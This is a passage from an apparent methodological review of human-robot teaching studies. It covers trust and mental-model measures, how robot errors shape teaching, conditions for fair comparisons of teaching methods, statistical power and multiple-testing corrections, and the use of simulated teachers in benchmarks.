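This result is encouraging for anyone who wants people to persevere with a clumsy learner, but it is also a reason for caution when measuring trust. The experimenters determined how the robot improved, so the teachers' extra confidence did not come from having produced a better robot. A teaching method that keeps people busy could therefore score higher on trust than one that doesn't, even if the robots are the same. In a thesis on robots as learning companions for children, Tarakli (2026) reports that deeper involvement in teaching made people feel more invested, but whether they viewed the robot positively depended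 strongly on its behaviour and transparency.

Moorman and colleagues asked whether watching a robot learn affects a person's trust in it when that person does none of the teaching. In their design, one group watches a video of a robot downloading the task from the cloud. Other groups watch it learn by trial and error alone, by trial and error with a person pressing buttons for good and bad, or with the help of a person's demonstrations. Everyone then sees the same video of the finished robot. They expected people to trust a robot more after watching it learn, and to trust it most after watching it learn with demonstrations.

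In their later summary of the results in *Impacts of Robot Learning on User Attitude and Behavior*, Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues highlight a different effect of the learning method, which is that people found the robot less human-like when its learning had involved more human input. People also viewed the robot more favourably in person than on video, and caregivers rated its success with the medicine lower than the general population did. The clearest differences therefore came from whether people saw the robot in person and what they knew about the job, so a comparison of teaching methods would need to keep both the same.

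### A robot that takes on its user's priorities

A robot can also learn from a person who is not trying to teach it. Bhat and colleagues had 24 students search 40 virtual sites, 23 of which contained threats. At each site, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without it reduced health by 5 points. The right choice depended on how much a person cared about health compared with time.

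Each student worked with three versions of the robot, in a balanced order. One kept its own fixed priorities and assumed the student shared them. Another estimated the student's priorities from their choices but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The third adopted the priorities it had learned. The students rated their trust on a slider after every site.

| Average measure | Fixed priorities | Learned but did not adopt | Learned and adopted |
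|---|---|---|---|
| Trust over the mission, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Muir's trust questionnaire, from 0 to 100 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Intention to rely on the robot, from 1 to 7 | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Adopting the student's priorities raised trust on every measure and lowered workload, calculated as the average of the NASA-TLX scales excluding physical demand. Learning those priorities without acting on them made almost no difference.

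The team performance score combined the health and time remaining, weighted by each student's stated priorities. It did not differ significantly between the three versions of the robot, but students felt they had performed better with the one that adopted their priorities. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the increase in trust was much clearer than any gain in performance, and anyone who used trust as a substitute for performance would have overestimated the benefit.

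The count of recommendations followed only partly measures reliance, because it includes recommendations that match what the person would have done anyway. Bhat and colleagues believe that the students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, and that they made much the same choices with all three versions of the robot. The version that adopted their priorities came to recommend those choices, so even a person who ignored it completely would appear to follow it more often than the other versions. To measure reliance, researchers could record a person's choice before showing the recommendation and count how often the recommendation changes it.

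High trust can make a person's choices less useful for learning, too. In the researchers' model, the chance that someone follows a recommendation is:

*P*(follow) = *t* + (1 − *t*)*p*

Here *t* is trust, from 0 to 1, and *p* is the chance that the person would have chosen that action on their own judgement. Suppose the robot is trying to infer whether a student would choose the armoured vehicle 90 per cent of the time or only 10 per cent. If trust is 0.2, the first kind of student follows a recommendation to use it 92 per cent of the time and the second kind 28 per cent, so agreement is good evidence for the first kind. If trust is 0.9, the figures are 99 and 91 per cent, so agreement is very weak evidence of what the student would choose, because both kinds usually defer to the robot.

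Before the experiment, Bhat and colleagues had simulated the task with different levels of danger. A mismatch in priorities lowered trust when threats were common but made little difference when they were rare. Trust was also low when the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious, even though their priorities matched perfectly, because the person judged each recommendation by what happened at that site and most precautions turned out to be unnecessary. The students faced only one level of danger, a fairly high one, so the experiment does not test either prediction.

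### What the teacher thinks the learner has learned

Trust condenses a teacher's opinion into a willingness to rely on the robot. That opinion rests on a more detailed picture of the robot, usually called a mental model. In *Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots*, Ramaraj lists its contents as the robot's knowledge, capabilities, shortcomings, goals and intentions. Researchers can test each part of the mental model separately, which is more informative than a single trust rating when a robot has learned some requirements and not others.

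*Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses a measure called mental model discrepancy, from Cakmak and colleagues' work with the robot Simon. The teacher rates how well the robot understands a rule, and the rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The discrepancy is that rating minus the robot's actual performance on objects that fall under the rule. Like the calibration gap, it is positive when the teacher overestimates the robot.

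In an online study, 87 people taught a virtual learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. The instructions were to use as few examples as possible while making sure the learner got it right. Everyone taught twice. The first time, the learner gave no sign of what it knew. The second time, it moved towards the bin where it expected the object to go before each object went to the right place.

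The learner came in three versions, and each person taught only one. The first version started with no preference among the possible rules. When it revealed its guesses, teachers judged it significantly more accurately on both rules, but it did not learn any better.

The second version started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin. Once teachers could see this, they used more of their examples to teach the outer ring, and the learner performed better.

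The third version could not perceive shape, so it could never learn the rule for the outer ring. People gave it significantly more examples when they could see its guesses, because they persisted until they realised that the rule was beyond it. Its final performance was slightly worse with this feedback than without it, but teachers overestimated what it could do by less. A study that measured only effort and task success would have missed this benefit and counted the feedback as a failure in this case.

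Everyone taught without feedback first, so practice may explain part of the improvement, although Huang and colleagues gave everyone a practice task to limit this effect. They chose this order because people who had already seen the learner's guesses would have known how it learned.

The measure also has a weakness: the teacher's rating and the learner's score are on different scales. The teacher rates how well the learner understands, while the learner's score is the average probability it gives to the correct bin. With three bins, a learner that guesses at random scores about 0.33. A teacher who correctly rates its understanding as 0 therefore appears to underestimate it by about 0.33. Asking teachers how many of the next ten objects the learner would sort correctly would put both numbers on the same scale.

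People had more trouble interpreting the feedback from a real robot. Seventeen students taught the same rules to a PR2, a two-armed robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Nobody told them what the gaze meant. Nine worked it out, and for these nine the robot learned better and the discrepancy shrank, though only for the inner ring. The others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from, and their teaching did not improve. The robot also turned its head more slowly when it was less sure, but almost nobody noticed.

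### Knowing when to stop teaching

A robot's questions can mislead the teacher about what the robot has learned. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that has learned to stack dishes but is unsure how high to carry them. To find out as much as possible, it might show one motion that stays low and stacks the dishes and another that stays high and never stacks them. The teacher sees the second motion and concludes that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

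Their method scores each possible question on what the robot would learn from the answer and, separately, on how well the question would show the owner what the robot already knows. In the example, the robot could show two motions that both end in a proper stack but start at different heights. The owner's answer still helps to settle the height, and the owner can now see what the robot has learned.

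Ten people taught a robot arm to stack dishes using each kind of question, and after any question they could stop teaching and put the robot to work. The researchers compared when people stopped with when the robot's learned behaviour first came close enough to what the person wanted, which took roughly two to four questions.

With questions chosen only for the robot's benefit, people never became confident enough to stop, and they answered the maximum of twelve. With the new questions, they stopped after about six. In the first case, people gave at least eight answers that the robot did not need. They did this extra work because they trusted the robot too little, and a study that fixed the number of questions in advance would not have detected it.

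The measure is inexact. The researchers set the threshold for when a robot was ready, and with a stricter one, fewer of the extra answers would have looked wasted. One person changed their mind several times about what they wanted, so it was unclear when their robot was ready.

In a second task, Habibian and colleagues secretly prevented the robot from learning one of three preferences (which cup to pick up). After twelve questions, people said which preferences they thought it had learned. With the usual questions, they were unsure about all three. With the new questions, they correctly identified the two it had learned and the one it had not. This kind of test is useful because teachers have to know which parts the robot has learned, and can't do well by guessing high or low on everything.

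Ratings of learning can be less dependable. In an earlier study with ten other people, the researchers used two opposing statements to ask whether the robot had improved. One was that it learned from the person's answers, and the other was that it kept asking things the person thought it already knew. Cronbach's alpha was only 0.25, so they did not analyse the pair further. The two statements may well measure different things, since a robot can learn steadily and still ask a question that seems redundant.

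### How a learner's errors change the teaching

Teachers act on their opinion of the learner while they are teaching. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, found that whether people tell a robot what to do or judge what it did depends on its latest performance, its overall progress and their growing or shrinking trust in it. A robot's errors can therefore change both how people teach it and the work involved.

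Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, measured this with six videos of a robot arm making a salad, each about 20 seconds long. In two of them, the robot added an ingredient correctly. In the others, it failed to grasp a cup, poured from an empty one, spilled onion outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. People marked the part of the video their feedback applied to. One group of 32 could rate the robot as good or bad, or choose an instruction such as "move to left". Another group of 30 typed whatever they liked.

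When the robot had made an error, people in both groups marked a shorter part of the video and gave more information. Those who could choose between ratings and instructions tended to rate successful attempts and give instructions after failed ones, while those who typed wrote more after failures. Errors increased teaching time in the group with a choice, but the people who typed took about as long whether the robot had succeeded or failed (*p* = 0.672).

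Comparing effort between teaching methods is complicated because effort can depend on the robot's performance as well as the form of teaching. If one method produces a robot that makes more mistakes early on, its teachers may give longer and more detailed feedback.

People rated the dishwasher pods as the worst of the four mistakes, yet they responded to them with a plain "bad" more often than to the other three. One participant explained that the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept", which a series of instructions could not easily teach. It would be wrong to take the simple rating here as a sign of low effort or little concern.

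The robot in the videos could not respond to feedback, so the study does not show whether the more detailed teaching would have helped it, or how long people would have kept teaching in that much detail. Some people still encouraged the robot. One wrote "you'll get it next time" after it failed to pick up the tomatoes.

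## What a fair comparison of teaching methods must hold constant

Researchers often say that a new teaching method is better because the robot reaches the same success with less effort from the teacher. That conclusion follows only if both methods had similar teachers, equally good interfaces and the same amount of practice. Teaching must also stop at a comparable point, and the researchers must count the same kinds of effort and treat failed attempts in the same way. A study that breaks one of these conditions can favour the wrong method even if all its measurements are accurate.

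### The same teachers

Some people teach robots better than others, so a method can look good because better teachers happened to use it. In *Benchmark for Skill Learning from Demonstration*, Rana, Chen and colleagues (2020) had nine people guide a robot arm by hand through four tasks: touching a target, pushing a box lid shut, pressing two pegs and writing an S on a whiteboard. Three had never used a robot, three had used robots but never taught one by hand, and three had done both.

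The researchers trained four learning algorithms on each person's demonstrations. They trained on the peg task twice, once as a single movement and once in segments, for a total of 180 models. Online workers then rated videos of 720 runs on the real robot. The teacher's experience had a significant effect on the ratings (*p* = 0.0389), and the clear difference was between the most and least experienced groups. If one algorithm had learned from the roboticists and another from the beginners, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of teacher experience for a difference between algorithms.

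The study avoided the problem because all four algorithms learned from the same recordings. A demonstration recorded in advance doesn't depend on what the learner does, so researchers can reuse it for any number of learners. The teacher's skill, practice, tiredness and equipment are then identical for every algorithm. Teachers' experience did not seem to help one algorithm more than another (*p* = 0.95), but with three people at each experience level, the study could have detected only a very large difference.

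Because every algorithm gets the same teacher effort by design, the comparison can show which robot does best with a given set of demonstrations but not which algorithm demands less of the teacher. Researchers could find that out by training each algorithm on, say, three, six and twelve of the recordings and checking how many it needs to reach a given level of success.

Even then, the number of recordings may understate the work. In an earlier version of the paper, Rana and colleagues (2019) explain that participants could repeat a demonstration until they were satisfied, and that the researchers kept only the last attempt. Someone who needed five attempts and someone who needed one therefore contributed the same amount of data.

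Corrections cannot be reused in this way, because they respond to one learner's mistakes. Suppose one mug robot swings too near the laptop and another tilts the cup. A recording of the owner pushing the first robot away from the laptop doesn't correct the second robot's tilting, and the number of pushes doesn't show how many the second robot would have needed. The difference grows as teaching goes on, because each correction changes what the learner does next, and therefore which mistake the teacher sees. Each algorithm needs its own teaching sessions, either with new people or with the same people after they have had more practice.

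In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten students teach a robot to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller and then continued in two ways, in an order that varied between students. In one, they gave 40 more demonstrations. In the other, they watched 40 of the robot's own attempts on video at half speed and used a mouse to mark what it should have done. The robots succeeded about 60 per cent of the time after the extra demonstrations and about 40 per cent after the corrections.

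The videos showed situations that arose only because the robot had made a mistake, some of which required it to back up or change direction quickly. The students also had trouble expressing what they would have done. When five of them tried to reproduce their own game-controller movements with the mouse, the two sets of movements correlated at 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it.

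The study therefore changed both the situations people taught in and the device they used. A better way of entering corrections might have closed part of the gap. In simulation, where a program supplied perfect answers, the two methods did equally well when the learner was a flexible enough model.

### The same interface and the same practice

Toris and colleagues carried out an early head-to-head test of different kinds of teaching in 2012, and Suay (2016), one of the researchers, later described it in full. Thirty-one people, six of whom considered themselves expert roboticists, taught a small humanoid robot to clear toy bugs that crawled around a table. The robot could pick up a bug, sweep one towards the pick-up point or wait, and it had to learn which action suited each position of the nearest bug. Everyone spent ten minutes with each of three algorithms:

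- With Interactive Reinforcement Learning, the robot tried out actions. The teacher rewarded or punished them on a screen and could narrow down the robot's next choice.
- With Behavior Networks, the teacher moved the robot's arms by hand, and the robot worked out which conditions should lead to which action.
- With Confidence Based Autonomy, the robot asked what to do when it was unsure. The teacher picked an action from a list or corrected the previous one.

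Confidence Based Autonomy did best on most measures, including how accurately people taught the robot to pick up and sweep. Participants preferred controlling the robot directly over giving feedback on what it had already done.

Each algorithm came with its own interface, so the study compared three combinations of algorithm and interface. Nobody managed to teach the sweeping action with Behavior Networks. The robot often registered a bug that the person had not meant to show it, and it did not display what it had registered. Many participants asked for more information about what the robot sensed and understood. A better display might have improved the results without any change to the learning algorithm.

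The information on people's screens can affect how well they help a robot. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), people played an online game in which they followed a written request to help a stranded robot. One group could see information such as labels for the robot's parts, and the other could not. The first group succeeded in 76.2 per cent of trials and the second in 47.9 per cent. Part of this gap came from comparing different requests. On the 321 requests that both groups received, the rates were 76.9 and 60.1 per cent. These people were helping a robot rather than teaching it, but unequal information on the screen could also distort a comparison of teaching methods.

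Practice can also change the result of a comparison. The researchers who ran the 2012 comparison could teach the robot with all three algorithms within ten minutes. With Behavior Networks, they needed less than a minute because they knew to turn the bugs off and place them by hand. If they had tested the algorithms only on themselves, they could have found that Behavior Networks took the least effort, even though the participants failed with it.

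When the same people try every method, they get practice during the study. The 2012 comparison used three orders, so that each algorithm came first, second and third about equally often. This balances general practice and tiredness, but not the effect of the previous method. Whenever Confidence Based Autonomy wasn't first, it came immediately after Behavior Networks, and people may be generous to a method they try straight after a frustrating one. Using all six possible orders would have balanced this as well.

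Even if half the people start with each method, the comparison is biased when practice carries over in only one direction. Suppose methods A and B both take 20 minutes when people use them first. Using B teaches people something that cuts A to 14 minutes, but using A does not help with B. Across both groups, A averages 17 minutes and B averages 20, so A appears faster even though both take newcomers the same time. Comparing only the first sessions would remove this error but discard half the data.

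### The same stopping point

Giving every method the same amount of time favours those that start quickly. Interactive Reinforcement Learning has to try actions many times before its behaviour settles. In an earlier experiment that Suay describes, an expert using the same algorithm took 14 minutes to teach a robot a small sorting task and 31 minutes to teach it a larger one. The participants in the 2012 comparison had ten minutes, and even the best of them taught the robot the right action for only about 22 per cent of positions. Some stopped giving rewards, or changed how they gave them, because they saw no improvement. The result shows that the algorithm is a poor choice for someone with ten minutes, but it doesn't show how the algorithm would compare with the other methods after an hour.

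If teachers decide when to stop, they may continue because the work is pleasant or give up because it is frustrating, as they did in Packard and Ontañón's study. Plotting success against teaching time avoids relying on a single stopping point.

### The same costs and the same treatment of failure

A method can appear to produce more from the same human effort when it has received more of that effort. In the ring-threading experiments for ThriftyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues included a robot that learned only from demonstrations recorded in advance. They gave it extra demonstrations to make up for the interventions that the other robots would receive, for a total of 4,004 human actions. ThriftyDAgger ended up with 6,840 human actions, 71 per cent more. Its robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 24 for the demonstration-only robot, and some of that advantage may have come from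 the extra data.

But the results evidently depended on when the person stepped in as well as how much they did. LazyDAgger's robot succeeded 48 times after 3,683 human actions, fewer than the demonstrations-only robot had. SafeDAgger's robot succeeded 24 times after 4,227 human actions, no better than the robot trained on demonstrations alone.

The same experiments show that failed attempts can reverse a ranking even when every method has the same budget. The last column of the table below is the total number of human actions during interactive training, including those in failed episodes, divided by the number of successes.

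| Method | Successful training episodes | Human actions per successful episode | All human actions per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 48 of 73 | 19.8 | 32.1 |
| LazyDAgger | 37 of 67 | 13.2 | 26.9 |
| HG-DAgger | 83 of 83 | 20.3 | 20.5 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 76 of 86 | 43.6 | 54.6 |

LazyDAgger takes about a third fewer human actions than HG-DAgger in successful episodes, but about a third more once human actions in failed episodes are included. HG-DAgger's figure hardly changes because all its episodes succeeded. In a block-stacking task from the same paper, including failed episodes raises SafeDAgger's figure from 40.5 actions to about 100.

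Leaving out the failures keeps the time limit from distorting the averages. But a method that never calls for help in difficult situations will fail in them, so its average will include only easy episodes. The total per success is more useful to someone who needs the task done, because failed attempts also take up that person's time. Neither column includes the time a teacher must spend watching under HG-DAgger.

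Averages that include failed trials can also mislead. Ekpo and colleagues included failed trials in their averages for time and actions, and they warn that a lower value does not by itself mean greater efficiency. People in their game had a limited number of tries at connecting two parts, so someone who used them all on wild guesses would have a short time but would not have helped the robot. Effort per success avoids this problem as long as there are enough successes to divide by.

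### What ten people can show

The first half of the usual claim, that two methods reach "the same success", often means only that the study found no significant difference. In a small study this is weak evidence. When everyone tries both methods, researchers usually calculate each person's difference between the two and test the average:

*t* = average difference / (*s* / √*n*)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from person to person, and *n* is the number of people. With ten people, *t* has to be at least 2.26 for the result to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The average difference must therefore be at least 2.26 / √10, or about 0.72 standard deviations.

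If the true difference were exactly that large, the result would miss the significance threshold by chance about half the time. The true difference has to be about one standard deviation for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the usual target for statistical power. With the same chance of detection, a study of 20 people can detect a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, and a study of 34 can detect a difference of 0.5.

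Suppose the difference between each person's NASA-TLX scores for two teaching methods has a standard deviation of 15 points across people. A study of ten people can reliably detect a true average difference of 15 points, but most design changes are likely to produce less than that. The study would detect a true difference of 5 points only about one time in six, and would then overestimate it, because the average difference in a sample of ten generally has to be almost 11 points to be statistically significant.

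The standard deviation in this calculation belongs to the differences, and it is small when people who rate one method highly also rate the other highly. If individual scores have a standard deviation of σ and the correlation between a person's two scores is ρ, then:

*s* = σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With a correlation of 0.5, *s* equals σ. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 0.63σ, and a study of ten people can detect a correspondingly smaller difference. This is the main statistical advantage of having everyone try every method. A study with two separate groups of ten can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3σ or more. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* planned for 30 participants who would each give repeated ratings, which was enough to detect a medium-sized change in trust if a person's ratings correlated at 0.5.

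Statistical power also differs between measures in the same study, so a sample that is large enough for one measure can be far too small for another. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) used 1,000 simulations of its experiment to estimate how often it would give a clear result. With 25 participants, the experiment would have unequivocally supported the main hypothesis only 41 per cent of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the figure was 90.3 per cent for one measure, how efficient participants found the interaction in a difficult task.

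Ten participants is a small sample even by the standards of neighbouring fields. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites an earlier survey that found a median of 20 participants in user studies at leading venues such as CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

Many trials cannot make up for few people, because trials by the same person tend to resemble one another. Ekpo and colleagues tested the advantage of seeing the extra information in several ways. It was highly significant when they treated the 321 requests as the units (*p* < 0.0001), weaker but still significant when they kept each person's trials together (*p* = 0.0106), and not significant when they reduced each person to a single success rate (*p* = 0.0759). The last test was harsh because it also gave up the matching of requests, but a study that reports only the first kind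 of test may look more certain than it is.

To claim equal success, researchers can state beforehand how large a loss would matter and then show that the data rule it out. Suppose robots taught with the new method succeed 5 percentage points less often, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 20 points worse to 10 points better. The difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of 20 points, which could easily outweigh ten minutes saved in teaching.

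### Rating scales and many tests at once

Studies usually measure workload and trust with ratings, which also need careful design and analysis. Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Four Years in Review*, examined 110 papers with rating data from a leading conference on human-robot interaction. Only three used both well-designed scales and appropriate statistical tests. The reviewers admit that their own earlier work did not follow best practice either.

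A proper Likert scale adds up the scores from several related statements, so that errors in single answers partly cancel out. Researchers often treat one question as a full scale, but Schrum and colleagues recommend at least four statements for anything as complex as trust.

Unequal steps on a scale can also make averages of single ratings misleading. Suppose four people rate the ease of method A at 4, 4, 4 and 4, and of method B at 3, 3, 5 and 5. Both methods average 4. But B is easier on average if people see the step from 4 to 5 as larger than the step from 3 to 4, and A is easier on average if they see it as smaller.

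Schrum and colleagues recommend analyzing ratings from single questions with tests that use only the order of the answers. They cite a comparison in which the *t*-test produced more false positives than a rank-based test with samples of 5 to 15 people. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters, but the ThriftyDAgger user study had a sample in that range (ten participants) and used single five-point questions.

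Rank-based tests can need more participants. *Understanding User Preferences of a Slope-Aware Variable-Admittance Filter* (2026), a study of a robot guide dog, planned for 12 participants and raised the number to 15 for this reason. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) instead used a cumulative link mixed model with 32 participants. This model treats ratings as ordered categories and accounts for each person giving several of them.

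Testing many scales makes a false positive more likely. If two methods are equally demanding and a researcher tests all six NASA-TLX scales at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant difference would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, if the scales were independent. The actual chance is somewhat lower because the scales tend to rise and fall together. Schrum and colleagues mention a study that deliberately demonstrated the problem by testing more than 200 diseases against people's star signs. People born under Leo were significantly more likely to go to hospital with gastrointestinal bleeding.

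The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. With six scales, a result is significant only if its *p*-value is at most 0.0083. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Ekpo and colleagues applied to the NASA-TLX scales, is less strict. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 1/6 of 5 per cent, the second with 2/6, and so on. The largest *p*-value that passes counts as significant, as do all the smaller ones.

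Suppose the six *p*-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045, 0.30 and 0.62. Without correction, four scales differ significantly. With Benjamini–Hochberg, three do, and with Bonferroni, only one does. Bonferroni limits the chance of even one false positive, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Correcting for multiple tests can change a study's conclusions. About 11 per cent of the papers that Schrum and colleagues reviewed had tested several items for one hypothesis without correction. When the reviewers applied the Bonferroni correction, an average of 40 per cent of the results in these papers stopped being significant. Those results may still be true, since a strict correction also hides real differences. With ten people and six scales, Bonferroni cuts the chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation from 80 per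 cent to roughly 50 per cent.

### One score or several

A comparison can meet all these conditions without settling which method to choose, because one method may be better on some measures and worse on others. The invented figures below describe two ways of teaching the mug robot. The trust measure is the size of the calibration gap. The last two columns convert every measure to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The score for time falls to zero at one hour.

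| Measure | Method A | Method B | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 70% | 90 | 70 |
| Teacher's time | 48 minutes | 12 minutes | 20 | 80 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 60 | 35 | 40 | 65 |
| Calibration gap | 10 points | 25 points | 90 | 75 |

If all four measures count equally, B scores higher than A, 72.5 to 60. If success makes up 50 per cent of the total, calibration 30, and time and workload 10 each, A scores higher, 78 to 72.

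The rule for converting time into points matters as much as the weights. Suppose the time score reaches zero after an eight-hour working day instead of one hour. A's 48 minutes then score 90 points and B's 12 minutes score 97.5. With equal weights, A now wins by 77.5 to 76.9, although the measurements and stated weights are the same as before.

Even a success rate can weight actions in ways that nobody chose. In the 2012 comparison, waiting was the right action for 77.1 per cent of the positions a bug could be in, so a robot that only waited would score 77.1 per cent. It would score 33 per cent if picking up, sweeping and waiting counted equally. Robots taught with Behavior Networks waited most accurately, partly because they waited unless somebody taught them otherwise. With that algorithm, participants whose robots scored higher tended to be slightly less satisfied (a correlation of −0.35),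 and Suay suggests that people judged the robot by how many bugs it picked up.

There is still a good case for a single score. Anyone choosing one method must weigh the measures against each other, and a formula makes those weights explicit. If researchers fix the formula before they collect data, they cannot pick whichever measure favours their method, and they need only one statistical test.

Reporting every measure is useful because the right weights depend on the owner. Someone with an injured wrist may care most about physical effort, while someone with small children may care most about spills. If a report gives only a combined score, readers can't recover the measures and weight them for themselves. A score can also count the same thing twice, for example when a slow interface raises both the teaching time and the workload. Some failings should rule a method out, so a minimum standard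 suits them better than a weight. If the owner won't accept a robot that spills three cups in ten, no time saved makes up for method B's success rate.

Researchers can combine the two approaches by naming one main measure in advance, reporting all the others, and stating which weights would change the verdict. In the invented example, if time is scored out of an hour and the other three measures share the remaining weight equally, method A wins only if success makes up more than about 54 per cent of the total weight. A reader who cares mostly about success can then choose A without accepting anyone else's formula.

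The weights given to different measures don't always affect which method ranks higher. When people supervised three robots at once, ThriftyDAgger did better than SafeDAgger on interruptions, human actions, completed threadings and pairs of cards found, so no weighting of these four measures would put SafeDAgger ahead. But when a person trained a single robot with each method, the ranking depended on how much weight each switch was given.

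## Simulated teachers and shared test protocols

A simulated teacher avoids several problems that make comparisons unfair when people do the teaching. It teaches every robot the same way, does not improve with practice and stops exactly when the researcher wants. But a method that works well with a simulated teacher may not suit human teachers.

### Why researchers use programs as teachers

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (2021) gives four reasons for avoiding human participants early in development: they cost money, take time, differ from one another and make experiments hard to repeat. Someone who takes part twice already knows the task and may be bored with it, whereas researchers can reset a simulated user after every run. They can also change one of its traits, such as how often it is wrong, and keep everything else the same.

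Repeated runs also add to the time a human teacher would need. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) ran each main comparison ten times in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preference queries. One of their experiments with a simulated four-legged robot allowed 2,000 queries per run. At 4.8 seconds per answer, the rate that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, a person would need about 2 hours 40 minutes for one run and 27 hours for ten.

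A simulated teacher also makes the result easier to score. Researchers can't directly observe what a person wants, so they can't check exactly how well a robot has learned it. A simulated teacher chooses according to a known reward, and B-Pref uses that same reward to score the robot. It then divides the score by the score of a robot trained directly on the reward, so a result of 1 means that the robot that learned from preferences performed just as well.

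### From perfect experts to tired ones

The simplest simulated teacher is a perfect expert, often called an oracle. For demonstrations and interventions, it can be a planning program or a controller that has mastered the task. For preference queries, it adds up the reward in each of two clips and picks the one with the higher total.

Lee, Smith and colleagues made five imperfect teachers by changing one thing about the perfect one at a time:

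| Teacher | How it differs from the perfect expert |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | Makes more errors when the two clips are close in quality |
| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time |
| Skipping | Declines to answer when neither clip is good enough |
| Equal | Calls the clips equal when their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of a clip |

If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards in the two clips, the stochastic teacher prefers the first with probability:

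*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β(*R*₁ − *R*₂)))

The constant β sets how reliable the teacher is. The benchmark sets β to 1, so the teacher picks the better clip 55 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2, and 95 per cent when they differ by 3. The myopic teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it, so a step ten places before the end counts about a third as much as the last one.

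The study's two learning algorithms did fairly well when the answers were correct but often poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. With the four-legged robot, the skipping and equal teachers were more useful than the perfect one, so a perfect simulated teacher doesn't set an upper limit on what people could achieve.

*An Evaluation Methodology* suggests judging a simulated user by three principles. It should do only what the intended user would do (consistency), be able to do everything that user might do (completeness), and sometimes behave unusually, as real people do (variation). A perfect expert fails on variation because it never makes mistakes. The mistaken teacher varies more, but it errs one time in ten even when the choice is obvious, so it would prefer a robot that drops the mug to one that delivers it more often than most owners would.

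The same paper lists traits that researchers can add, including limited availability, patchy knowledge, shifting goals and slow responses. To simulate limited attention, a program can draw a random number at each step to decide whether the teacher responds, and another to decide whether the response is right. If the teacher responds 30 per cent of the time and is right in 80 per cent of those cases, the robot gets good advice at 24 per cent of steps and bad advice at 6 per cent. To simulate delay, the program holds each response back for a few steps. A correction meant for when the mug passed the laptop might then arrive when the mug is over an empty part of the table, and the robot would learn to swerve there.

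Fatigue needs a rule for how performance declines. *CANINE* (2026) simulates people whom a robot guide dog is coaching, so its simulated people are pupils rather than teachers, but the formula could be adapted:

fatigue penalty = λ × max(0, *N* − *N*₀) × *G*

*N* is the number of recent attempts, *N*₀ is the number a person can make before tiring, λ sets how fast fatigue grows, and *G* scales the penalty to the skill. Suppose one teaching method needs 25 answers and another needs 40. Only the second method tires the simulated teacher if *N*₀ is 30, and neither does if it is 50. The researcher has to find the right *N*₀ by studying people, since the simulation can only show what follows from a given value.

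Adding flaws to a simulated teacher also doesn't guarantee that it will behave more like a person. According to *Teaching is a Process* (2026), people use feedback to communicate what they want rather than to hand out rewards, and their teaching becomes volatile when the robot doesn't learn as they expect. A program that rates every action by a fixed reward doesn't reproduce either of these behaviors.

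*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives an example of a trait missing from simulated users. It describes an assistant that learned to ask clarifying questions by practicing on simulated users whose impatience followed a simple model. Some of what the assistant learned carried over to people, but participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a pattern the impatience model was not designed to capture. The paper suggests that people may stop once they feel they have said enough. If so, their patience depends on what the questions are about as well as how many there are.

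### Whether simulated and real teachers rank methods alike

A simulated teacher can be unrealistic and still be useful for comparing methods. If it raises every method's success rate by ten points, their ranking stays correct, but the ranking can be wrong if the simulation helps some methods more than others.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated robots on preferences from scripted teachers and from people. The average score across seven datasets was 78.6 with scripted teachers and 75.5 with people. The gap was larger on some tasks. With people instead of scripted teachers, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking task and rose from 105.7 to 109.3 on a hopping task.

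The paper made this comparison for only one method, so it does not test whether simulated and human teachers would rank methods the same way. But it does show that the gap can be large enough to change a ranking. A rival method that scored 100 on the walking task with either kind of teacher would lose by 8 points with simulated teachers and win by 9 with people.

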